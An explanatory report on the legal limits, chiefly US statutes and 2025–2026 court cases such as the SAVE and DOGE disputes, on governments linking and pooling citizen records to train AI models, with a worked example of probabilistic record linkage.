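# Legal barriers to governments pooling citizen records to train powerful AI

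## What does it mean to pool citizen records and train AI on them?

Governments hold tax, benefit, health, identity and immigration records on almost everyone they govern. Privacy statutes, secrecy rules for particular kinds of data, and court decisions limit what officials may do with those records, including how far public bodies may share them with each other. Legislators wrote some of these rules, such as the US Privacy Act of 1974, to stop the state from assembling files on individuals. The rules now also affect governments that want to combine their records into one dataset and train an AI model on it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model has learned patterns in the data. Whether a government may do this depends on how it obtained the records, who wants them now, and whether it can claim an exemption, most importantly one for national security.

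### Why the records sit apart

Tax returns, benefit claims, visa applications and records of hospital visits are all administrative records. *Using administrative data for randomized evaluations*, from the research network J-PAL, defines such records as information that organisations collect and store mainly to run their operations rather than for research, usually while delivering a service. Unlike surveys, these records cover nearly everybody, and hardly anybody can opt out.

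Much of the separation between databases is accidental. The UK government's *State of digital government review* attributes this to old systems, risk-averse cultures, unclear regulations and differing standards. Some of the British tax authority's systems run on COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, and need extra software before they can share data. Departments also treat data as property, and in extreme cases a body that has supplied data to another cannot get it back.

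Some of the separation between agencies' records is deliberate. In *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, Cody Venzke (2025) of the American Civil Liberties Union traces the US rules to President Nixon's use of tax data and personnel records against political opponents, and describes the Privacy Act as one of the laws that Congress passed in response. *The Trump Administration Is Using Americans' Sensitive Data*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that friction between agencies checks overreach because no single office can see all of a person's records.

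### What each side wants

American officials put fraud first among their reasons for pooling records, and the word appears in the title of President Trump's March 2025 order against "information silos". British officials talk more about services. *Connecting data to enable modern digital government* (2026), on the Data in Government blog, describes a project that tests whether joining what different services know about small children could get them help before they start school. *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026), from Britain's technology department, DSIT, announces further projects to test how public bodies can join up their data, including through AI. According to the UK government's review, data sharing has also saved over 500,000 police hours, because 41 forces can now call up a driver's licence photograph at the roadside.

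Training AI is another reason to pool citizen records. Larry Ellison, cofounder of Oracle, told a summit in Dubai that countries should unify their citizen data so that AI models can use it. According to Fortune (2025), he complained that a government's data sits in "3,000 databases" rather than one. Oracle sells databases, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the technical point is fair because a model can only learn how income relates to illness if its training data links the two.

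Critics answer that a joined dataset is dangerous whoever runs it. *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information* (Guariglia and Trujillo, 2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns of a government "super database" that officials could search or query with AI. Venzke expects dossiers on nearly everyone that presidents of either party could misuse. In 2015 intruders took the background-check forms of more than 21 million people from one US agency, and the Center for American Progress argues that a central store would make any such theft more harmful. The center also expects some people to stop filing taxes or seeking care once they learn where their data goes.

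Critics and supporters of pooling agree on more than their slogans suggest. Among the critics, the Center for American Progress accepts that separate databases hamper services and fraud detection, and Venzke favours temporary links built for a stated purpose. Among the supporters, the British officials concluded that better use of data does not need a single central database. The evidence fits this middle ground. The roadside photograph is a lookup of one item about one person, so its success supports narrow links rather than a merger. The two sides still disagree about standing pools, and training AI pushes governments towards creating one.

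### How officials join the records

Record linkage means joining entries about the same person from different databases. Data matching, which US law calls computer matching, is narrower. It means comparing two lists to find people who appear on both or whose details conflict, such as someone who claims food aid in two states. Officials pool records when they keep the joined entries as one dataset.

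Records are easy to link when they share an identity number. The Scandinavian countries give each resident one number for health care, courts, tax, military service and schooling. Harron, Dibben and colleagues (2017) report in *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* that linking records this way produces only marginal error. Britain has no such number. Its tax and benefits departments use the National Insurance number, England's health service uses the NHS number, Scotland's uses a third number, and schools don't reliably use any of them.

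The government of a hypothetical country of 60 million people wants to join its tax, benefit and health registers and train a model on the combined data. The tax office and the benefits agency identify each person by the same number, so they can join their files exactly. The health service uses a different number, so software must match patients to taxpayers by name, birth date, sex and postcode.

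One method uses a fixed rule, such as requiring all four identifiers to match. This rarely links records from two different people, but it misses a true match whenever someone has mistyped a date. Names alone cause many problems. Harron and colleagues note that in Brazil, one dataset may hold all five of a woman's names and another only the first and last.

The alternative is to score each pair of records. For each identifier, analysts estimate how often it agrees when two records belong to the same person (*m*) and how often it agrees by chance when they belong to different people (*u*). Agreement adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score, and disagreement adds log₂((1−*m*)/(1−*u*)), which is negative. In the invented country, each taxpayer has one true counterpart among 60 million patients, so the score must reach about 26 before a match is as likely as not, since 2²⁶ is roughly 67 million. Agreement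 on sex adds 1. About one in 29,000 pairs of strangers share a birth date, so agreement there adds nearly 15. Agreement on a surname that one person in a thousand has adds 10. These add up to about 26, and if the postcode also agrees, the match is close to certain. But the postcodes may differ because the taxpayer has moved and told only one office. If 15% of true pairs have addresses that differ like this, the disagreement lowers the score by almost 3, and the chance of a match falls to about one in eight. Real systems use more identifiers, and adding the scores assumes that each identifier varies independently of the others, which may not be true.

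Somebody must then choose the score at which two records count as the same person. A strict threshold misses true matches, while a loose one links records that belong to different people. Doidge, Christen and Harron call this trade-off generally inescapable in *Quality assessment in data linkage*. Say the invented country has 35 million taxpayers, finds 97% of their health records, and gets 99% of its links right. Even with these good results, about a million taxpayers would have no medical history in the pooled data, and some 340,000 would have somebody else's.

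Record-matching errors are also unevenly distributed. Doidge and colleagues list age, gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status among the traits commonly associated with them. The errors can do immediate harm when officials act on the results. According to Venzke, California's unemployment system froze or delayed payments to millions of people, often because matching failed on typos, hyphens, nicknames or names too long for the database. The same mistakes are harder to spot in training data, because they don't hold up a payment that someone is expecting.

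Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to linking records. Matching every taxpayer against every patient would take about two quadrillion comparisons, but analysts compare only plausible pairs, such as people with the same birth date, which cuts the number to about 70 billion. Splink, a free tool from Britain's justice ministry, can link a million records a minute. British officials now propose "reference spines", shared ways of confirming that records in two systems refer to the same person, while each register stays where it is. A spine does not itself pool the records, but a government with a good one could pool them quickly.

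Academic researchers have long worked with linked records. As a safeguard, a trusted third party in many countries links the records using only names and identifying numbers, while the researchers see only the contents with those identifiers removed. Even so, Harron and colleagues regard full anonymisation as virtually impossible if the data is to stay detailed enough for research.

### Training, retrieval and running a model

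A government can use AI on these records without training it, most simply by running a finished model over them, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. An official might use the model to summarize one benefit claim or to score a million claims for fraud. Bavaria's data protection commissioner, the BayLfD, often treats this like the use of office equipment, so the public body must check whether it needs the tool for the purpose at hand (*Datenschutz bei KI-Projekten in der bayerischen Verwaltung*, 2026). The output can still raise new problems. In one of the commissioner's examples, an AI system on a town's tourism website estimates visitors' sexual orientation or religion from their queries. The town then holds sensitive data that nobody gave it, and needs legal grounds for having it.

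In retrieval, software splits documents into short passages and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together. When an official types a question, the software finds the nearest passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. This too leaves the weights unchanged. Germany's data protection authorities stress in the DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) that an agency can easily correct or delete a database entry, or show it to the person it concerns, but cannot easily do the same with what a model has learned. Privacy law also applies to retrieval, however. The vectors usually still count as personal data, according to the BayLfD's *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, and the DSK adds that connecting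 a database to an unlawfully trained model does not make the training lawful.

Training changes a model's weights, whether developers start from nothing or fine-tune an existing model with, say, an agency's old letters and decisions. The process starts well before the computation, when somebody collects the data or redirects it from another use, then cleans, structures and labels it. The Bavarian guidance requires a legal basis even for removing identities from the data beforehand. A legal basis is the consent, statute or public task that makes a use of personal data lawful. *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*, from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats training a model and deploying it as different purposes. Under this guidance, a developer that reuses personal data must assess whether training is compatible with the reason for collecting it.

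The requirement to state a specific purpose may apply differently to different kinds of model. A general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, learns from very broad data and can do many tasks, so its builder struggles to name a specific purpose in advance. Several groups told the ICO that "developing a model" is too broad to count as one. A government that only wants its chatbot to answer questions about benefit rules doesn't need citizen records. A population model, of which a few already exist, learns from the records of most people in a country, typically as a dated sequence of events for each person, and predicts later events such as a job loss, hospital stay or death. Its purpose is easier to state, but training it requires records on nearly everyone, usually with each person's records linked.

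### Four points at which law applies

The invented country has planned how to link its registers and now wants to go ahead. Its lawyers have to start with why the data was collected. The tax office gathered incomes under a statute that lets it assess tax, and doctors recorded diagnoses to treat patients. Under the rule of purpose limitation, a body may not use data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one, so the rest of the analysis depends on whether the original statute, form or notice covered building a model. The government can reword next year's forms, but this would not change the terms under which it collected its existing records.

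The next step is disclosure. The health service, for example, must give its register to the body running the project, and perhaps to a contractor. The legal questions are whether the law allows that particular transfer, and whether special secrecy rules for tax or medical data forbid what general privacy law would permit. A reference spine complicates the matter. If each register stays where it is and software queries all of them at once, lawyers will argue over whether any disclosure has occurred.

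Even if a government obtains the records lawfully, training AI on them needs a fresh legal basis, such as a new statute, unless it counts as a compatible further use. The project team will probably delete names and identification numbers first and say that the rest is no longer personal data. That may be wrong, because a history of earnings, claims and diagnoses may fit only one person in the country.

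The last issue is how the model is used. The benefits agency runs it to pick claims for investigation, and a year later the border agency asks for access. Which bodies may use the model, for which decisions, and what can people do if they think their score is wrong? The right to challenge a score matters especially to people whose records were matched to someone else's medical history. If a court finds two years later that the health service broke the law by handing over its register, the government can quickly delete the joined dataset, but the model will still retain what it learned from it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require "algorithmic disgorgement" in such cases, so that agencies could not keep benefiting from systems developed with unlawfully used data.

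## What do United States statutes forbid?

American law on pooled records began as a reaction to a plan to pool them. Federal agencies had 121 computers at the end of 1957 and 1,006 by mid-1962, according to the law review article *The Privacy Act of 1974* (Zang 2024). In 1961 Congress also let the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) identify taxpayers by Social Security number, which the government had introduced in the 1930s to record earnings for benefits. Agencies now had large machine-readable files and a common key for linking them, and economists wanted to use the files. A committee under Richard Ruggles of Yale counted more than 600 major datasets in 20 agencies, on about 100 million punchcards and 30,000 tapes (Kraus 2013, *Statistical Déjà Vu*). In 1965 it proposed a national data center that would preserve the files and open them to researchers.

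Two more reports backed the idea. Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, thought gathering the files in one place mattered less than letting researchers link records across them, which is roughly what a reference spine does today. A task force under Carl Kaysen then endorsed the center in 1966. Kaysen told senators the next year that the center could not combine the agencies' data unless it identified people, by Social Security number for instance. This was hard to reconcile with a Budget Bureau official's earlier assurance to a House subcommittee that nobody intended to organise the data around individuals.

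The subcommittee's chairman, Cornelius Gallagher, accepted that the planners did not want dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". Newspapers were harsher, and a New York Times editorial warned of an "Orwellian nightmare". The planners had barely prepared for such criticism, and Dunn later called his neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight". The Budget Bureau promised that the center would hold only samples and summaries, not records on everyone. By May 1968, according to the press report *Americans on File*, the project had stalled, although five government reports in two years had favoured it. That August the House subcommittee recommended postponing the center, and nobody ever built it.

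By then Congress had turned to the records agencies already held. A 1966 Senate survey found more than three billion records on individuals. Some agencies did not reply to a later study led by Senator Sam Ervin. Kraus also cites a 1968 Look magazine article pointing out that agencies could match each other's files, so a data center existed in effect even if nobody founded one. According to History News Network, the legislators who wrote the Privacy Act feared "cradle to grave" dossiers and computer decisions for which nobody would be accountable. The Watergate scandal gave them the chance to pass the Act in 1974.

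### How the Privacy Act works

*The Privacy Act of 1974* defines a record as any information about an individual that an agency maintains and that contains a name, number or other identifier, such as a fingerprint or photograph. A system of records is a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by one of those identifiers. Documents that nobody searches in this way are therefore not a system of records, however much they reveal about people.

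The Privacy Act binds federal agencies but not states or cities. It protects citizens and permanent residents. It does not cover the dead, according to *A Privacy Act Primer* from AISP, a data-sharing centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Agencies that keep records on citizens and on foreigners who are not permanent residents in one system may treat everyone in it as protected, but they don't have to.

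The central rule of the Privacy Act of 1974 bars an agency from disclosing a record from a system of records, by any means, "to any person, or to another agency" unless the individual it concerns requests or consents to the disclosure in writing. Some of the Act's twelve exceptions are narrow, such as those for disclosure to Congress or under a court order, but a few bear directly on AI.

Within an agency, officers and employees may see a record if they need it to do their jobs. AISP gives the example of an IRS agent who opens a taxpayer's file to audit that taxpayer's business. Lawyers call this the "need to know" exception, and it requires no public notice.

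To share records outside the agency, officials mostly rely on routine use. A routine use can be rare, but the agency must have published it in advance, and its purpose must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the two purposes, a test from earlier appeal decisions. The case concerned SAVE, a citizenship-checking system, and the ruling is now on hold.

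The exception for law enforcement is narrow. The head of the agency that wants the records must ask in writing, specifying which portion it wants and for which enforcement activity. These requirements suit a request for one suspect's file but would be hard to meet for a whole register. Texas invoked the exception in the SAVE case, but nobody had made the required written request.

Two more exceptions cover statistical work. Agencies may give records to the Census Bureau for a census or survey. They may also give records to anyone for statistical research, if the recipient promises in writing to use them for nothing else and the agency first puts them into a form that does not identify individuals.

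The Act also requires agencies to tell the public what records they hold. Whenever an agency creates or revises a system of records, it must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, listing the kinds of people and records in the system and every routine use. It must announce a new use at least 30 days ahead, invite comments, and give advance notice to Congress and the White House budget office (OMB). Forms used to collect the data must state the main purpose and the routine uses. An agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or presidential order, and any records it uses to make a decision about someone must be accurate enough for the decision to be fair. Intelligence and police agencies can exempt some of their systems from many of these duties.

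The Privacy Act's penalties are weak for such an ambitious law. People harmed by an agency can sue, but they collect money only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. The Act sets a minimum award of $1,000, which could have made a breach affecting millions of people ruinous, but the Supreme Court held in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) that only people who prove actual damages can claim it. Zang counts this decision among those that undercut the Act. Judges can order an agency to release or correct a record, but the Act gives them no express power to stop a disclosure. Plaintiffs who want that turn to the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions.

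Officials also commit a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, if they knowingly make a forbidden disclosure or wilfully keep a system of records without publishing the required notice. In *DOGE, DHS, and data matching*, the campaign group Papers, Please! argues that anyone who merges federal databases without a notice commits the second offence. The statute's text supports that reading if the merged data forms a new system of records and the official acted wilfully. The group says the criminal provisions are rarely enforced and expects no prosecutions.

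### What the 1988 amendments added

The Privacy Act of 1974 contained no special rules for computer matching, and agencies came to justify it with routine-use notices. Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act. The 1988 act defines a matching program as a computerised comparison of two or more automated systems of records, or of one such system with records from outside the federal government. The comparison must either check whether people qualify for federal benefits, help recover money paid under those benefit programs, or involve federal personnel and payroll files.

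Before an agency hands over records for such a program, both sides must sign a written agreement that states the legal authority for the match, estimates the savings, lists every data element and gives the approximate number of records. The agreement must also set start and end dates and procedures for destroying the records afterwards. The recipient may not copy the records or pass them on unless a law requires this or the match cannot work without it. The agreement goes to Congress and takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. It lasts at most 18 months and can be extended once, for a year, if the program does not change.

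Each agency involved needs a data integrity board made up of its own senior officials. The agency's inspector general, if it has one, sits on the board but may not chair it. The board reviews the agreement and normally may not approve it without an analysis showing that the match is likely to pay for itself. If the board refuses, the director of OMB can overrule it after finding that the match is lawful, cost-effective and in the public interest.

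The strongest protection is that an agency may not cut, suspend or refuse a benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them time to contest it, usually 30 days. Verification means checking the facts about that individual, such as whether they had access to a bank account found in the match. The board can waive verification for simple data on identity and benefit amounts if it has high confidence in the data. An agency can also act sooner if waiting would threaten public health or safety.

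The U.S. Congress left many comparisons outside these rules:

- comparisons that produce aggregate statistics without personal identifiers
- research or statistical projects whose data officials may not use in decisions about specific people
- comparisons by a criminal law enforcement agency to gather evidence against a named person whom it is already investigating
- several kinds of tax matching, including matching for tax administration
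- comparisons for foreign counterintelligence or for security clearances
- comparisons in which an agency uses only its own records, unless it means to act against federal staff

Congress has since added others, including one in 2010 for the health department's searches for fraud and one in 2016 for inspectors general.

Opponents of pooling most readily quote section 9 of the 1988 Act, under which nothing in the amendments authorises an agency to set up a national data bank that combines, merges or links information on individuals from other agencies' systems, or to link federal systems directly. But section 9 is a rule for interpreting the amendments and does not itself ban anything. It stops officials from claiming that a matching agreement permits a data bank, but it does not block one that another statute permits. If no other statute permits the data bank, the disclosure ban of 1974 forbids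 it.

### Stricter laws for particular records

Several kinds of record have legal protection in addition to the Privacy Act. Section 6103 of the tax code, which Congress tightened in 1976, makes tax returns and information drawn from them confidential unless the code names the recipient and the purpose. The IRS therefore cannot widen access by publishing a routine use, as the Privacy Act would otherwise allow. Some other agencies have access because Congress has added dozens of exceptions to the code, each with its own conditions. An official who wilfully leaks a return commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison.

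The Social Security Board's first regulation, issued in 1937, protected the confidentiality of Social Security records. Congress put the rule into statute in 1939 but let the agency make exceptions by regulation. A newer provision, which gives the agency no such power, forbids officials to disclose Social Security numbers and related records that they hold under any law enacted since October 1990. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that officials broke this rule when they opened Social Security data to SAVE. The holding settles less than it seems to, because the government did not dispute that the rule forbade the disclosure. It argued instead that nobody could sue over the rule and that other statutes allowed the sharing.

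Census answers have the tightest protection. Title 13 of the US Code lets the Census Bureau use them only for statistics, and only sworn staff may see an individual's answers. The bureau may collect records from other agencies under the same title, but it may not send individual records back. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA) extends similar rules to data that any federal agency collects under a promise to use it only for statistics. It defines a statistical purpose as describing or analysing groups without identifying their members, and excludes any use that affects a particular person's rights or benefits. Breaking either law can bring up to five years in prison.

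### Would moving records to a training cluster be a disclosure?

If the invented country had these statutes and federal agencies held its tax, benefit and health registers, the tax office would be disclosing records, on any reading, if it copied its file to another agency's computers, because the ban covers every means of communication. Leaving each register in place would probably not avoid disclosure. When officials connected SAVE to the Social Security files so that it could search them, the judge treated this as a disclosure both to the department that runs SAVE and to the states that use it. A reference spine that fed joined records to a training cluster would disclose them in much the same way.

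An AI system, or at least the company behind it, may also be a recipient of the records. *Using AI to Improve the Government* (Frazier, 2025) makes this argument about staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, who reportedly fed Department of Education data into an AI system. Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, cites court rulings that an agency discloses a record when it gives someone access, even if it transfers nothing. He concludes that whichever company ran the AI system received the department's records. He also argues that none of the usual exceptions applied, because the DOGE staff were not department employees and so could not claim a need to know, and only the department could publish a routine use for its records.

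Frazier concedes that the question is closer if the model ran on the government's own computers. He argues instead that the DOGE staff's access was probably a forbidden disclosure by itself. That may be right, but it would be equally true if they had opened the files in a spreadsheet, so it has nothing to do with AI. Little of his argument applies when a department's own analysts load its records into a model on its own machines, because no other person or agency receives anything, and software is not a "person" in any ordinary legal sense.

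An agency that hires a contractor to run a system of records must apply the Privacy Act's requirements to that system, and the contractor's staff face the same criminal penalties as officials. The Act does not clearly make them employees for the need-to-know exception, so agencies commonly publish a notice listing disclosure to contractors as a routine use. An agency can therefore often resolve Frazier's objection to an outside company with a contract and a notice, as long as the company works for the agency's purpose and doesn't keep the data to improve its own products.

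The invented country might try to avoid any disclosure by having each agency train the model in turn on its own machines and pass on only the weights. It is disputed whether those weights are themselves records. The method would also defeat the purpose of pooling, because no step of the training would join a person's income to their diagnoses.

### Can an agency train on its own records?

The Privacy Act has an exception for agency employees who need records to do their jobs, and it probably covers training a model that serves the agency's own work. If a benefits agency has its analysts train a fraud model on past claims, they have a fair case that they need those claims. But an auditor needs one taxpayer's file, while a training team asks for everybody's, including those of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. The exception sets no limit on the number of records, and an agency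 would answer that a model needs ordinary cases to recognise unusual ones. A critic could argue that the agency should have used a sample or removed details that the task did not require.

How much an agency can do alone also depends on its size. The Act counts a whole executive department as an agency, and the health department, for example, runs both Medicare, the insurance program for older people, and Medicaid, the one for people on low incomes. If the invented country kept benefits and health in a single ministry, its lawyers would argue that joining the two registers was an internal matter. The Act's drafters were thinking of barriers between agencies, but a government can change where those barriers fall by reorganising its agencies.

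An agency may still have to give public notice before training on its records. The 30-day rule covers "any new use or intended use" of the information in a system, which read alone would include training. But the phrase appears in a provision about publishing routine uses, so an agency could argue that purely internal uses need no notice. Tax records are better protected from this argument because section 6103 limits even the tax office's own staff to purposes such as tax administration. That would allow training a model to select returns for audit, but not one to predict illness.

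### Can a notice authorise training across agencies?

The tax office could not use a notice to share its returns, because section 6103 overrides it. The benefits and health agencies could try to share their records by publishing a routine use for "training AI models". This would take about a month, and they would have to accept comments, but no outside body would have to approve it. Papers, Please! describes the separation between databases as a policy that officials can change "at the stroke of a pen", which is nearly true of the notices themselves.

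The compatibility requirement is harder to meet. Someone who applies for a disability payment gives medical details so that the agency can decide the claim, and a model that spots forged medical certificates in such claims has a similar purpose. A population model meant to predict deaths, job losses and moves abroad does not, and its builders could hardly justify it by citing future benefits they have yet to identify. Sharing records to train such a model would very likely fail the SAVE court's test. The judge in that case found no link between running Social Security and checking voters, and rejected the argument that everyone already uses Social Security numbers for identification.

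In 1987 OMB gave agencies a looser test, advising that a routine use could include uses they considered "necessary and proper". Officials relied on this advice in the SAVE case, but the judge refused to follow it, partly because the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes. If the judge's view prevails on appeal, a notice alone will not authorise a general training set. Zang's account of how courts treated the Act in earlier decades is a reason not to count on that outcome.

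The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted a line of cases suggesting that when an agency collects people's data, it must tell them of a routine use on the form itself. The judge left the question open because neither side had argued it. If those cases are right, a notice published today would not cover records the agency had already collected, and a population model would have to wait until agencies had gathered enough data on new forms.

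### Is training a match?

Joining registers before training is a computerised comparison, and whether it counts as a matching program depends on why officials are doing it. The training that follows compares no registers, because they have already been joined.

If the benefits agency wants to use the tax register to build a model that catches false claims, the linkage arguably serves to verify eligibility, so the 1988 rules apply. Those rules are poorly suited to model training. The agency can list its data elements and estimate savings, but it must also set an end date and destroy the joined records, and a model trained on them would still work after the agreement lapsed. The text does not require the agency to destroy the model too, and Congress had little reason to consider this in 1988.

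Fewer of these duties apply when the purpose is broader. Officials who link the registers to study how people's lives unfold are not checking anyone's eligibility, and they also fall under the research exclusion if they don't use the data for decisions about individuals. They would need no matching agreement or board, but they would still need an exception to the disclosure ban, because the 1988 rules add conditions to sharing but do not authorize it.

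If the benefits agency scores next year's claims with the finished model and only its own files, the matching rules would not apply, because they don't cover an agency that compares its own records. A claimant whom the model flags may therefore have no statutory right to independent verification, even though the model was trained on other agencies' data. The claimant would have to rely on the general duty to keep accurate records and on whatever appeal rights the benefit program provides.

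Pooling records through the Census Bureau has the best legal footing. The Privacy Act lets other agencies send the Bureau records, section 6103 lets the IRS supply some tax data, and Bureau staff already link such records for research. They could train a model on the linked records to describe outcomes for groups of people. If the border agency then ran that model on a named traveller, it would be using statistical data in a way that Title 13 and CIPSEA are meant to prevent, unless a court decided that the model no longer counted as the data.

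## Have American courts stopped the government from combining its databases?

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243 against "information silos". It directed agency heads to give chosen federal officials prompt access to all unclassified records, and to let agencies share and consolidate those records, so that the officials could look for waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had 30 days to drop internal guidance that hindered this. The order also called for access to data from state programs that receive federal money, including Medicaid and food aid.

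An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and this one applies only as far as the law allows. Judges therefore had to decide whether the data sharing that followed was legal. Several have found that it was not, but in two of the largest cases the Supreme Court let the sharing continue while the lawsuits went on.

### DOGE and the Social Security files

Trump created DOGE on 20 January 2025 and ordered agencies to open their unclassified records and computer systems to it. One of those agencies, the Social Security Administration (SSA), has a record on everyone who has ever received a Social Security number, and medical histories of people who have claimed disability payments. Two unions and a campaign group sued in February.

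A former acting chief of staff at the Social Security Administration said that people looking for fraud there normally start with anonymised data and open identifiable files only where something looks suspicious. A federal judge in Maryland set a similar rule in her injunction of 17 April 2025. DOGE staff could use anonymised data after the usual training and background checks, and could see particular identifiable records if they explained in writing why they needed them. The Fourth Circuit appeals court voted nine to six against suspending the injunction.

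In *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended the injunction limiting DOGE's access to Social Security records on 6 June. In a short order, the Court listed the usual factors, such as who is likely to win and who would suffer harm in the meantime, and concluded that they favoured the government. It did not discuss the Privacy Act. Justice Jackson dissented, objecting that the government had never explained why DOGE needed identifiable data on everybody. The order left open whether the Act's need-to-know exception covers access that broad.

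In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the Maryland court. DOGE staff at the SSA had passed data through an outside company's server in March 2025, shortly before the judge first restricted their access. The SSA had not approved the server and could not determine what data had gone there or whether it was still stored.

### How officials joined SAVE to the Social Security files

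The citizenship-checking system SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) dates from 1986, when Congress wanted a way to verify the immigration status of people applying for benefits. For decades it mainly searched Department of Homeland Security (DHS) records. Officials looked up one person at a time, usually by immigration number. Few people born in the United States have one, so SAVE could seldom find them.

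A second executive order of March 2025, on elections, directed DHS to help states check the citizenship of voters. DHS and the SSA signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the expanded system a week later. An election office can now upload a spreadsheet of voters with their names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. The system sends the list to the SSA, which compares each entry with its master file. The SSA then tells DHS whether the number, name and birth date match, and whether the person has died. It also sends a citizenship code and the place of birth. If the office supplied only the last four digits of a number, DHS receives all nine. The office sees either a confirmation of citizenship or a request for more information. If SAVE cannot confirm a voter's citizenship, the office must ask the voter for proof.

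This is formally a lookup that leaves each register where it is, but an office that looks up every voter in a state can download the results as one file and so end up with a joined list. According to government figures reported in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), by September 2026 the expanded system had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them as potential noncitizens, or roughly one in 2,300.

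Some of the people flagged were citizens. Immigrants who become citizens don't have to tell the SSA until they want a new card or claim a benefit, so its files still list some of them as noncitizens. The SSA had cautioned that its citizenship data might be out of date for other uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Texas asked four naturalised members of the League of Women Voters to prove their citizenship. Officials cancelled two of the members' registrations, and both were still off the rolls when they gave statements to the court.

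DHS had published Privacy Act notices for earlier changes to SAVE but published none before this launch. Its internal privacy reviews in July and September 2025 described the new system as noncompliant with the Act. The government's lawyers would not say in court whether the Act applied, but they conceded that the change was big enough to need a notice if it did. DHS and the SSA published notices that autumn, after a hearing in the case, and declared most of the changes effective before anyone could comment.

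### The judgment of June 2026 and the first appeals

The League of Women Voters, several of its branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused emergency relief in November because they had not shown irreparable harm. States kept checking their voter rolls, and the plaintiffs returned to court with members whose registrations officials had cancelled. On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan ruled that the new system broke the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. She vacated (legally set aside) the system and the two notices. She did not rule on the plaintiffs' claims about inaccurate records or the 1988 matching rules because her other findings were enough to decide the case.

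After the judgment, the government changed its argument and said for the first time that any disclosures were consistent with the Social Security confidentiality rule. In July, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) declined to suspend its judgment on this basis but invited the government to request a full hearing on the new argument. The government went to the appeals court instead.

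On 4 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), two of the three appeal judges also refused to grant extraordinary relief on arguments that no court had examined. They noted that states could still use the older version of SAVE. Judge Katsas dissented. According to Smith (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders*, his view was that SAVE returned information about people whom states had already identified and did not hand over their Social Security numbers. This fairly describes what an election office receives, but it does not cover the transfer from the SSA to DHS, which can include a full number that the office never supplied. The majority thought that a court would need to establish what information passes at each step before it could judge the argument.

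Proceedings in Florida weakened the judgment while it was in force. Several states had earlier settled a lawsuit there on terms that gave them the new search functions, and on 7 July a judge ordered DHS to restore those functions for them. Ten days later, the League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion to Enforce Summary Judgment Order* (2026) accused the agencies of violating the June judgment by reading it too narrowly.

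### Why the Supreme Court let SAVE run again

On 25 September the Supreme Court suspended the judgment by six votes to three. In an unsigned opinion, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority accepted that the plaintiffs could probably sue but found that they would probably lose because of section 1373 of the Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996.

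Section 1373(a) bars any government entity or official from prohibiting or in any way restricting another from exchanging information with DHS about a person's citizenship or immigration status, "notwithstanding" any other federal, state or local law. Lawyers know the section mainly from disputes with cities that told their staff not to help immigration officers. The majority reasoned that if nobody may block such an exchange, Congress must have authorised DHS to ask for the information and receive it. Otherwise an SSA official would have to break either section 1373 or the Privacy Act, which Congress is unlikely to have wanted. It concluded that section 1373 likely supersedes restrictions on disclosure in other statutes. It found support in section 1373(c), which requires DHS to answer state and local agencies that ask about someone's status.

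Justice Jackson, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, replied that section 1373 restrains entities, officials, persons and agencies. When the Privacy Act bars a disclosure, the restriction comes from an act of Congress, which is none of these. On her reading, section 1373 stops a mayor or an agency head from forbidding disclosures but does not override other statutes, so the SSA official faces no dilemma. The majority called this distinction illusory because an official who cites a law to refuse a request is still restricting the exchange of information.

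Both readings are plausible. Jackson's respects the list of actors the section binds but gives the word "notwithstanding" less effect. The word would still have some effect, for instance on statutes that let an agency write its own secrecy rules, such as the 1939 provision on Social Security records. The majority's reading gives the word its full force but finds a broad exception to federal privacy law in a section that never mentions privacy. It also fits the complaint about missing notices less well than the one about disclosure. A duty to publish a notice and wait 30 days delays an exchange without forbidding it, so the government needs the phrase "in any way restrict" to cover delay as well.

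The justices also disagreed about harm. The majority stressed that the judgment kept DHS from answering states as it thought best, including through individual checks, which federal law allows in the last 90 days before an election, when it bars systematic removals from the rolls. Jackson wrote that the majority had ignored the harm to lawful voters and "only looks at one side of the scale" (Stella, *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*).

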